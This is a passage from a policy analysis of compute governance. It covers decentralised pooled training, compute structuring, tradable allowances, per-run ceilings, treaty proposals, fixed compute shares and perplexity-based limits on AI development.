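Copies that train separately drift apart, and merging them loses some of what each has learned. In the original tests of DiLoCo, with a model of 150 million weights on eight sites, this loss had little effect. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from synchronised training with the same compute. When the sites merged every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%. But the model was tiny by current standards, and most of the tests started from a partly trained model.

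Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trained models from scratch and merged the copies every 30 steps. They compared the loss with that of synchronised training on the same amount of data:

| Model size | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million weights | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million weights | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
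| 2.4 billion weights | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty for pooling grows with the number of sites but shrinks as the model gets larger, so model size alone will not make pooling impractical.

Epoch AI estimates that the penalty for training across eight sites instead of one is equivalent to dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to train an equally good model. This implies that n sites with c FLOP each would match one site with about n⁰·⁸ × c FLOP. A hundred participants with 10²⁵ FLOP each would have 10²⁷ FLOP between them, but their run would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a single site. The estimate extends a trend far beyond the eight sites that Charles and colleagues tested, and it may be too pessimistic for very large models.

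A few big holders would lose much less by pooling than many small ones. In the four-firm market, trade left A with 40 allowances, B with 30, C with 20 and D with 10. If B, C and D pool their 60 units, the same formula makes their run equivalent to about 48 units, although no firm in the register holds more than 40. With dedicated cables they would lose almost nothing.

Reinforcement learning is easier to pool than pre-training, because the computers that generate the model's attempts at tasks need to send back only the attempts and their scores. Kryś and colleagues say that training may involve a thousand passes through the network to generate attempts for each pass that updates the weights. A single high-end Apple desktop can therefore contribute attempts from a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, though it could not take part in ordinary training. The start-up Prime Intellect coordinated more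 than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights.

### The largest public runs

Lidin and colleagues report that Covenant-72B is the largest run so far in which separate owners trained a model together over the internet. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight per token, so the model's 72 billion weights and 1.1 trillion tokens imply about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares this run with two earlier ones, using the same formula.

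| Run | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | A run of 10²⁷ FLOP is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 17,000 times |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 3,500 times |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,100 times |

At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, with no more than 20 at a time. Each needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. They trained for 20 minutes, exchanged updates for about 70 seconds and repeated the cycle, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for INTELLECT-1.

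Covenant-72B was a respectable model by the standards of 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than Llama on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues point out that the models also differ in their data and training recipes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Pooled training doesn't always produce good results. The version of Consilience that they tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would produce.

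Decentralised training runs are still much smaller than frontier runs, but the gap has been closing. Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have recently grown fivefold a year. At those rates, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that this growth will last long enough. It first compares decentralised training with Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and at its peak could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. A more generous comparison is the Bitcoin network, which has about $30 billion of equipment, enough money to buy a data centre able to do a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth will probably not be the main limit, but that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

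The small amount of investment in this field supports that conclusion. Its start-ups had raised around $145 million by mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Anthropic spent about that much on compute every three days in the first half of 2026. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 and INTELLECT-2 over the internet but returned to centralised training for the larger INTELLECT-3.

But a binding cap would make it easier for pools to catch up. Epoch AI assumed that frontier runs would keep growing when it estimated five and a half years. If a cap stopped that growth, pools still growing 20-fold a year would close a thousandfold gap in about two years and four months, provided that small participants were exempt or could get allowances.

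### Why small limits do not limit the run

If each of n accounts may use L units of compute, together they can supply a training run of n × L units. The same is true of limits on individual chips or buildings. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes, among other measures, tamper-proof limits on the FLOP that hardware will perform. Such a limit applies to one piece of hardware, so it would restrict a large run only if something also restricted how many pieces could work together.

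Even an aggregate cap that halved the world's supply of compute would leave ample room for a pooled training run of 10²⁷ FLOP.

A limit on purchases also doesn't stop an organiser from paying people to contribute compute. Covenant-72B's participants earned rewards when a validating program rated their updates as improving the model. In effect, the organiser was renting their compute. In an allowance market, an organiser could use other people's allowances this way without owning any.

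Splitting up compute to avoid a rule is called compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to structuring in finance, where someone breaks up a transaction to stay below the amount that banks must report. Most pooling isn't meant to evade rules. Covenant's organisers published their model and methods, and people join such projects because they can't afford a data centre. But an open project and a deceptive one can produce the same model, so a rule meant to prevent dangerous runs should cover both.

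### Adding up the compute

The most direct answer is to count compute by model, regardless of who owns the chips. The European and Californian thresholds already apply to the compute behind one model. Twenty participants who contribute 10²⁴ FLOP each would produce a model at twice the European threshold, although each contributes only a tenth of it. An allowance scheme could also count compute by model if holders had to hand in their allowances against a named model.

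Someone then has to track the run's total compute and be responsible for it. This is easy when one company coordinates the sites. Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer run would have no off switch and no obvious person to hold responsible, though they add that no project had become fully decentralised by July 2025. Covenant-72B let anyone take part, but its developers still chose the data, extended the schedule when fewer people joined than expected and changed a setting when progress stalled, so a regulator could have held them responsible. If a run had no organiser, the law could make every participant liable, but hundreds of participants in different countries would be hard to pursue.

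A second approach is to treat related holders as one. The American rule on rented chips already does this by taking a customer's ultimate parent company into account. But a rule based on common control would not cover B, C and D, which have different owners. Covering them would require a rule about cooperation, like the one American securities law has for investors. Investors who agree to act together count as a single shareholder and must disclose a joint stake of more than 5%. A compute regulator could likewise add up the allowances of developers that agree to train a model together.

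A regulator could also require joint projects to register before training begins, naming an organiser, listing the participants and estimating the total compute. New participants would update the entry as they joined. This would take an honest project little extra work, since it has to track contributions anyway. Covenant-72B recorded its participants on a blockchain, which let its developers count at least 70 of them. But the record identifies accounts, which can be transferred, so the regulator would still need to know who controlled each one.

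Cloud companies could supply some of that information. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) treat them as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as banks are for financial regulators. A cloud company could check who its large customers are, record how much compute they use and report unusually large jobs. Al Ramiah and colleagues would extend identity checks to chip buyers and keep a global registry of the hardware.

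A single cloud company sees only its own share of a pooled run. Kryś and colleagues therefore think structuring will be hard to detect unless providers share information, and they say work on identity checks and monitoring is progressing too slowly. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, they derive a detection method from what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. Even if the method works as they expect, it depends on cloud companies, so it will miss chips that participants own themselves, as volunteers often do.

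These rules have drawbacks. Kryś and colleagues argue that decentralised training could reduce the concentration of power and let hospitals or other owners of private data contribute to a model without handing the data over. In the four-firm market, D can take part in a run as large as A's only by joining a pool. Banning pools would protect the firm with the most allowances, so the case for counting pooled compute is stronger than the case for a ban.

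### Is pooling too slow and visible to matter?

A 2025 Transformer article states the reassuring view in its title, *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Kryś and colleagues broadly agree that the largest companies will stay ahead, because they can adopt any method that works for decentralised projects and still have far more chips. Three Berkeley professors, who consider a global pause in frontier training feasible, argue in Mint that training a model well beyond current ones would occupy hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. They think so much hardware would be hard to disguise.

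Others think that distributed training will undo any limit on compute. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers may be able to do frontier-scale training without the large data centres that many proposals rely on to find them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a still more sceptical critic, Mueller, who says that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that regulating it would require controlling all such computing. The review adds that large runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

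A pool of large companies would be visible, since it would involve a few well-known firms, contracts between them and probably new cables. It would not be slow, because three frontier developers could combine their compute with little loss of efficiency. Only their rivalry stops them now. A government could handle this case with registration and a rule that adds up the compute of cooperating firms.

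Volunteers and small companies are a harder case, although they are much further behind. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that their pools will pose little threat for several years to a cap meant to stop anyone from going beyond the current frontier. But if the cap is meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, better training methods will help even a pool that never grows beyond the scale of Folding@home. Such a pool could supply 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the compute in a 10²⁷ FLOP run. If methods improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, it could match today's 10²⁷ FLOP model in a little over four years, or in about six if it needed six times as much compute as a single data centre. Hardly any aggregate cap would be tight enough to prevent this, because the run would use only about a ten-thousandth of the world's annual supply of compute.

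## Would a ceiling on each training run make trading safe?

A ceiling on the size of each training run would remove one danger of trading, that the leader buys enough compute to train a far larger model than before. Developers could still buy compute for experiments, additional training runs and running more copies of a model.

### A tradable limit and a fixed one

In a two-layer design, developers trade allowances under an aggregate cap, and a separate rule forbids any run above a set size. If hᵢ is the number of allowances developer i holds, Q is the cap and R is the ceiling, the rules are

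h₁ + h₂ + … ≤ Q

compute behind any one model ≤ R

No number of allowances buys an exemption from the second rule.

The ceiling resembles the pollution limit for one place in Montgomery's system of ambient permits, except that a training run is like a place with only one polluter. Cuts by other firms can't offset a larger run, so the regulator may as well set a fixed limit.

### Second layers in pollution markets

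The American sulphur market had a second limit of this kind. An owner could buy as many allowances as it liked, but no trade could push sulphur dioxide above the national air-quality standard anywhere (Berck, Helfand and Kim, 1999, *Spatial variation in benefits and costs*). If another 600 tons would raise sulphur dioxide around a power station to the standard, an owner who bought 1,000 allowances could use only 600 of them there.

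RECLAIM, the Los Angeles scheme, used two zones instead of a ceiling on each plant. Inland plants could buy permits from either zone, but coastal plants could buy only coastal permits, because the sea wind carries their emissions inland. This rule was looser than a ceiling because a single coastal plant could still buy every coastal permit.

It is unclear whether the second layer of rules changed much in either market. Such a rule has an effect only if it stops a trade that firms want to make. In Los Angeles, evidence of an effect would be a lasting gap between coastal and inland prices. In the sulphur market, it would be plants holding allowances they could not legally use. Modelling before the sulphur programme had suggested little need to restrict trade by location, so the local standard may rarely have stopped plants from using their allowances. A compute ceiling would have to do more,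 because it would block the purchases that the richest developers most want to make.

Berck and colleagues also work out when restricting trade is worth the cost. They compare trade within zones to trade across a whole region, for a regulator who gives every firm the same number of permits because it doesn't know how the zones differ. The average advantage of zones per firm is

W/(2C₂) + (A₂ − C₂)V/(4C₂²)

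V measures how much the average cost of cutting pollution varies between zones. W is the covariance between that cost and the damage from pollution, and is positive if pollution does the most harm in the zones where cutting it is expensive. C₂ measures how steeply the cost of another cut rises as firms cut more, and A₂ measures how steeply its benefit falls.

If every ton from a given firm does the same damage, A₂ is zero, and zones are better when W is more than half of V. For example, zones and free trade do equally well if a ton emitted in a zone does an extra $5 of damage for every extra $10 it costs to cut a ton there. If the extra damage is $8, zones are better.

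Compute probably fits the pattern that favours restrictions. The leading developer will pay the most for extra compute, and will also do the most harm with it if harm depends on the most capable model. If harm rises steeply with the size of a run, A₂ is large too, which strengthens the case for restrictions.

### Four firms under a ceiling of 30

In the four-firm market, free trade left A with 40 of the 100 allowances, B with 30, C with 20 and D with 10. If each run has a ceiling of 30 units and each firm puts all its allowances into a single run, A stops buying at 30. Sharing the remaining 70 among the other firms in proportion to their weights would give B 35, so B also has to stop at 30. C and D split the last 40 two to one.

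| Firm | Before trade | Free trade | With a ceiling of 30 | Net gain, free trade | Net gain, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 40 | 30 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| B | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 26.7 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| D | 25 | 10 | 13.3 | 0.58 | 0.25 |

About 73% of the total gain from trade survives, and the largest run grows by 20% instead of 60%. D, the weakest firm, loses the most. A can no longer bid for D's allowances, so the price falls from 0.10 to 0.075 and D earns less from selling. A loses very little because it pays less for its last few allowances.

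The first few units of trade bring most of the gain, so a fairly tight ceiling costs little:

| Ceiling | Growth in the largest run | Share of the gain from trade that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20% | 73% |
| 35 | 40% | 95% |
| 40 | 60% | 100% |

The level at which a run becomes dangerous matters more than these percentages. If that level is 35 units, the ceiling of 30 prevents every dangerous run, while free trade would allow one. If it is 25, free trade allows two developers to make dangerous runs and the ceiling allows three, because C keeps more than 25 allowances under the ceiling. A ceiling slightly above the danger threshold can therefore be worse than none if harm depends on how many developers cross it.

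A ceiling well below the threshold would be safer, but it can make the aggregate cap redundant. With a ceiling of 20 units per run, four runs use at most 80 of the 100 allowances. Unless firms want compute for something else, the other 20 have no buyer and the price falls to zero.

A compute regulator would also need the power to stop a run that exceeds the ceiling, because a fine might be too small to deter it. At the going price of 0.075, A would pay 0.75 for ten more allowances, and a run of 40 units would be worth 1.15 more to it than a run of 30. A would therefore gain 0.40 before any fine, so it would still break the rule if the fine were 0.30. Sulphur regulators could rely on a fixed fine per ton because one plant's excess did limited damage.

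### Several runs under one owner

If a firm can make more than one run, A can buy 40 allowances and train two models of 20 units each. It complies with the ceiling and still holds as much compute as it would under free trade. A limit on holdings, which says how many allowances one developer may own, is therefore a separate rule. Some fisheries with tradable catch quotas have one. Each rule stops some things that the other allows:

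| What the firms do | Does a run ceiling of 30 stop it? | Does a holdings limit of 30 stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A buys 40 allowances for one run | Yes | Yes |
| A buys 40 allowances for two runs of 20 | No | Yes |
| A buys 40 allowances, then uses 10 for a run and 30 for experiments | No | Yes |
| B and C hold 25 each and pool them in one run | Yes, if the regulator counts by model | No |

A could also train a model with 30 units and then spend ten more on fine-tuning it. To prevent this, the ceiling has to apply to all the compute used to make a model, including the compute that trained any earlier model it builds on. A strict version would also count the compute used to train models that generated some of the training data, although that could mean tracing a long chain of models made by different companies.

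A holdings limit restrains the leader more than a run ceiling does, but it also hurts customers more. It would stop A from buying extra allowances even to answer customers' questions, which a run ceiling would allow. A regulator could limit only the compute that a firm uses for research and training, but would then have to check how every firm uses its chips.

### The ceilings people have proposed

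Published ceilings are far below the size of current frontier runs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals by Miotti and Wasil, Tolga Bilge, Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a more detailed draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction.

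| Proposal | Rules begin at | Only an international laboratory may train above | Nobody may train above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | – | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | – | – |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |

The proposed limits vary so widely partly because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous. Even Bilge's outright ban starts at a fortieth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. These proposals aim to stop frontier development or put it under international control, and none of them relies on trading. With a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, the world's chips could perform about 200,000 of the largest permitted runs in a year, so the aggregate cap would barely affect how large a run could be.

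Under the MIRI draft, a developer needs approval for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing before the run starts, and they check that it uses only training methods from an approved list. Officials can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. Existing models may have used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, so the draft separately limits their further training to 10²³ FLOP.

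The draft also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of peak speed, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the approval rule but would struggle to break the ban. Chips in different buildings count together if they have fast links or work on the same job, so the rule covers some pooling that a simple limit per building would miss. The draft doesn't limit how many chips one owner may have inside monitored sites.

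In a scheme with two thresholds, the regulator can also specify in advance how they will move. For example, the threshold for the ban could rise slightly every day, so that relaxing the ban never causes a sudden jump in capability, and drop quickly if someone discovers a method that saves compute. The regulator could also reserve part of each large run's compute for safety tests during training.

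The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would cap how fast a model runs as well as the compute used to train it. A speed cap covers some of the harm from inference that a training ceiling misses, but its effect depends on what counts as one system. Suppose the limit were 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the combined peak speed of about 100,000 H100s. Each copy of the half-trillion-weight model in the earlier example needs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, so a limit on each copy would hardly constrain it. If the limit applied to all cooperating copies together, it would allow two million of them.

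Arms control has precedents for ceilings on single items. A 1974 treaty capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons each, which Scher and colleagues say slowed the development of larger warheads. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each navy's total battleship tonnage and also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. Navies could not sell tonnage to each other, and a market in it would have made little sense, because a government that sold tonnage would have strengthened a navy it feared.

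### Lowering the ceiling over time

A fixed ceiling permits more capable models every year as training methods improve. If efficiency triples each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁷ FLOP in a little over six years. They also cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A timetable for lowering the ceiling can allow for steady improvement but not for a jump like that.

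They want a very low ceiling but concede that limiting compute alone would not be enough. They argue that better algorithms would keep raising capability until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous. They would therefore restrict the research itself, though they dislike doing so, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

Most proposals rely on frequent revision instead. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would have governments meet at least once a year to review the threshold, while Heim and Koessler suggest revising it as often as every couple of months. Existing laws are slower to change. The EU AI Act lets officials change its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but according to *Beyond the Threshold*, revisions take years.

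The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it, and the United States and China would each have a veto there. If either preferred a loose ceiling, it could block a tighter one indefinitely. It would be safer to cut the ceiling automatically each year unless both countries agreed to cancel the cut.

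Lowering the ceiling also reduces training's effect on the price of allowances. Suppose methods improve threefold in a year and the regulator cuts the ceiling on each run from 30 units to 10. If each of the four firms makes one run, the runs use at most 40 units, and the other 60 allowances are useful only for experiments and inference. After a few more years of such cuts, training would hardly affect the price. For the cap to keep constraining training, the regulator would have to lower it too, which would also take compute away from customers.

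### Fixed shares of each company's compute

A regulator could control how companies use their compute instead of how much they put into one training run. *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, suggests that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable, including both experiments and training.

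AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes requiring companies to publish the results of their safety research and most of its code, because the line between safety research and other research is blurred. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its rivals. But companies may keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid disclosing them, making the experiments less useful. The plan therefore starts with a 5% minimum for safety research and raises it once the disclosure rules work.

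In November, Dean and Larsen proposed a similar limit, under which a company could use at most, for example, 15% of its compute for capabilities research. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up a more lasting agreement.

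A share works like a ceiling that moves with the size of the company. If s is the largest share that a company may spend on capabilities research, its biggest run cannot exceed

s × hᵢ

With a share of 5%, A could use 2 of its 40 units for research and D could use half a unit of its 10. If A bought ten more allowances, it would gain only half a unit for research, so the share greatly reduces A's reason to outbid its rivals. The share also covers experiments, which a run ceiling doesn't. But A can raise its own limit by buying allowances, which it couldn't do with a fixed ceiling.

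Without a cap on total compute, growth also weakens a limit on the share used for research. In Dean and Larsen's made-up disclosure, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, but if the company's total compute triples every year, research compute returns to its old level in about 16 months. Fixed shares would therefore work better under an aggregate cap than as a replacement for one.

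Companies could also move research outside their own data centres. A developer might sell compute to another firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The developer would appear to be serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data from outside or training on customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies to check. Dean and Larsen suggest that each company publish how it allocates its compute about every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it claims do not advance capabilities.

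The AI Futures Project admits that a constant share has another weakness. It adds most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, although the time would be more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and could also help with safety research. One alternative is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would slow progress less at first and more later. It would also limit what a developer could do with extra allowances, since it could run more copies of an old model but not use its newest one for research. IFP would wait until automated research passed a risk threshold before shifting compute to other uses.

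The AI Futures Project would prefer a system that limits risk directly, if governments can make it work. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's plans, and each company might have to keep its chance of causing an existential catastrophe below 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together have a 40% chance of causing one within about 17 months. If anyone could measure risk that accurately, developers could trade permits for risk, and it would no longer matter who held the compute. But the estimates would depend on the assessors' judgment, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute is a cruder limit, but it applies equally to everyone.

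### Limits on how good a model may be

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed limits based mainly on how well a model predicts text. His measure is log-perplexity, the loss in a scaling law, which falls as a model improves. Developers would agree on a level that none would pass until they reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at around 0.76, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

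A limit of this kind adjusts itself as methods improve. In the scaling law from earlier sections, a run of c FLOP with algorithmic efficiency A has a loss of (Ac)⁻ᵏ. If the loss may not fall below L, then

c ≤ L^(−1/k) / A

When methods become three times as efficient, the permitted compute falls to a third without anyone revising the rule. With k = 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 takes about five times as much effective compute. If methods became three times as efficient each year, they would provide that increase in 18 months with no additional FLOP. This is only an illustration, since real losses have a floor that nobody knows.

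For this reason, an employee of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argues in a personal capacity that perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A performance limit would also be compatible with trading, since A could buy 40 allowances and still could not pre-train a model past the limit, however efficient its methods.

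However, the measure misses many gains in capability. Pachocki himself points out that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, scored about the same because most of the progress between them came from post-training and reasoning. A limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

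Comparing companies is also difficult. Developers use different training data and test their models on different text, and OpenAI measured the published scores on its own internal code. Pachocki thinks companies could compare themselves fairly if they were more open. But they have always tried to score well on this measure, and under a limit they would have a reason to score badly. A developer could leave material like the official test out of its training data, or replace that material with data that improved other abilities.

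The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the essay, which doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it would start. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) reports that a day after the essay appeared, no agreement had been signed and no other developers had replied publicly.

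### Is a simple rule good enough?

Defenders of compute ceilings mostly accept that compute is an imperfect measure of danger, but they value it because outsiders can verify it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) gives this reason. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists things inspectors could examine, such as a chip's speed and memory and the connections between devices.

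An inspector who knows the number of chips, the time and the speed can tell whether a training run broke a compute ceiling without understanding the model. For example, 50,000 H100s running for 30 days at 40% of peak speed perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which exceeds a ceiling of 10²⁵. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. A compute ceiling lets a regulator refuse a run in advance.

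This is a good argument for a ceiling as one of the rules, because a limit based on a better measure of danger is no use if nobody can enforce it in time. But it doesn't show that trading below the ceiling is safe, because most of a developer's compute can go to uses other than final training runs. If the ceiling stopped A from making its run bigger, A could still buy allowances for experiments and automated research, and find methods that made its next run more capable at the same size.

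The ceiling also doesn't limit the use of a dangerous model that already exists. Its owner could buy allowances to run more copies without training anything. Scher and colleagues want to act before anyone trains such a model, partly because controls on inference would have to be more intrusive.

A ceiling also treats all buyers alike, so a developer with poor security can buy allowances up to the same limit as one that guards its weights well. This matters much less if the ceiling is low enough that no permitted model could cause a catastrophe. With a ceiling near the current frontier, the regulator would still have to decide who may buy allowances.

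Because the ceiling is the same for every buyer, the United States and China could accept it without agreeing on which of them is trustworthy. But a common ceiling also lets the country that is behind catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their agreement, and a market that let Chinese developers buy American allowances would bring that loss sooner.
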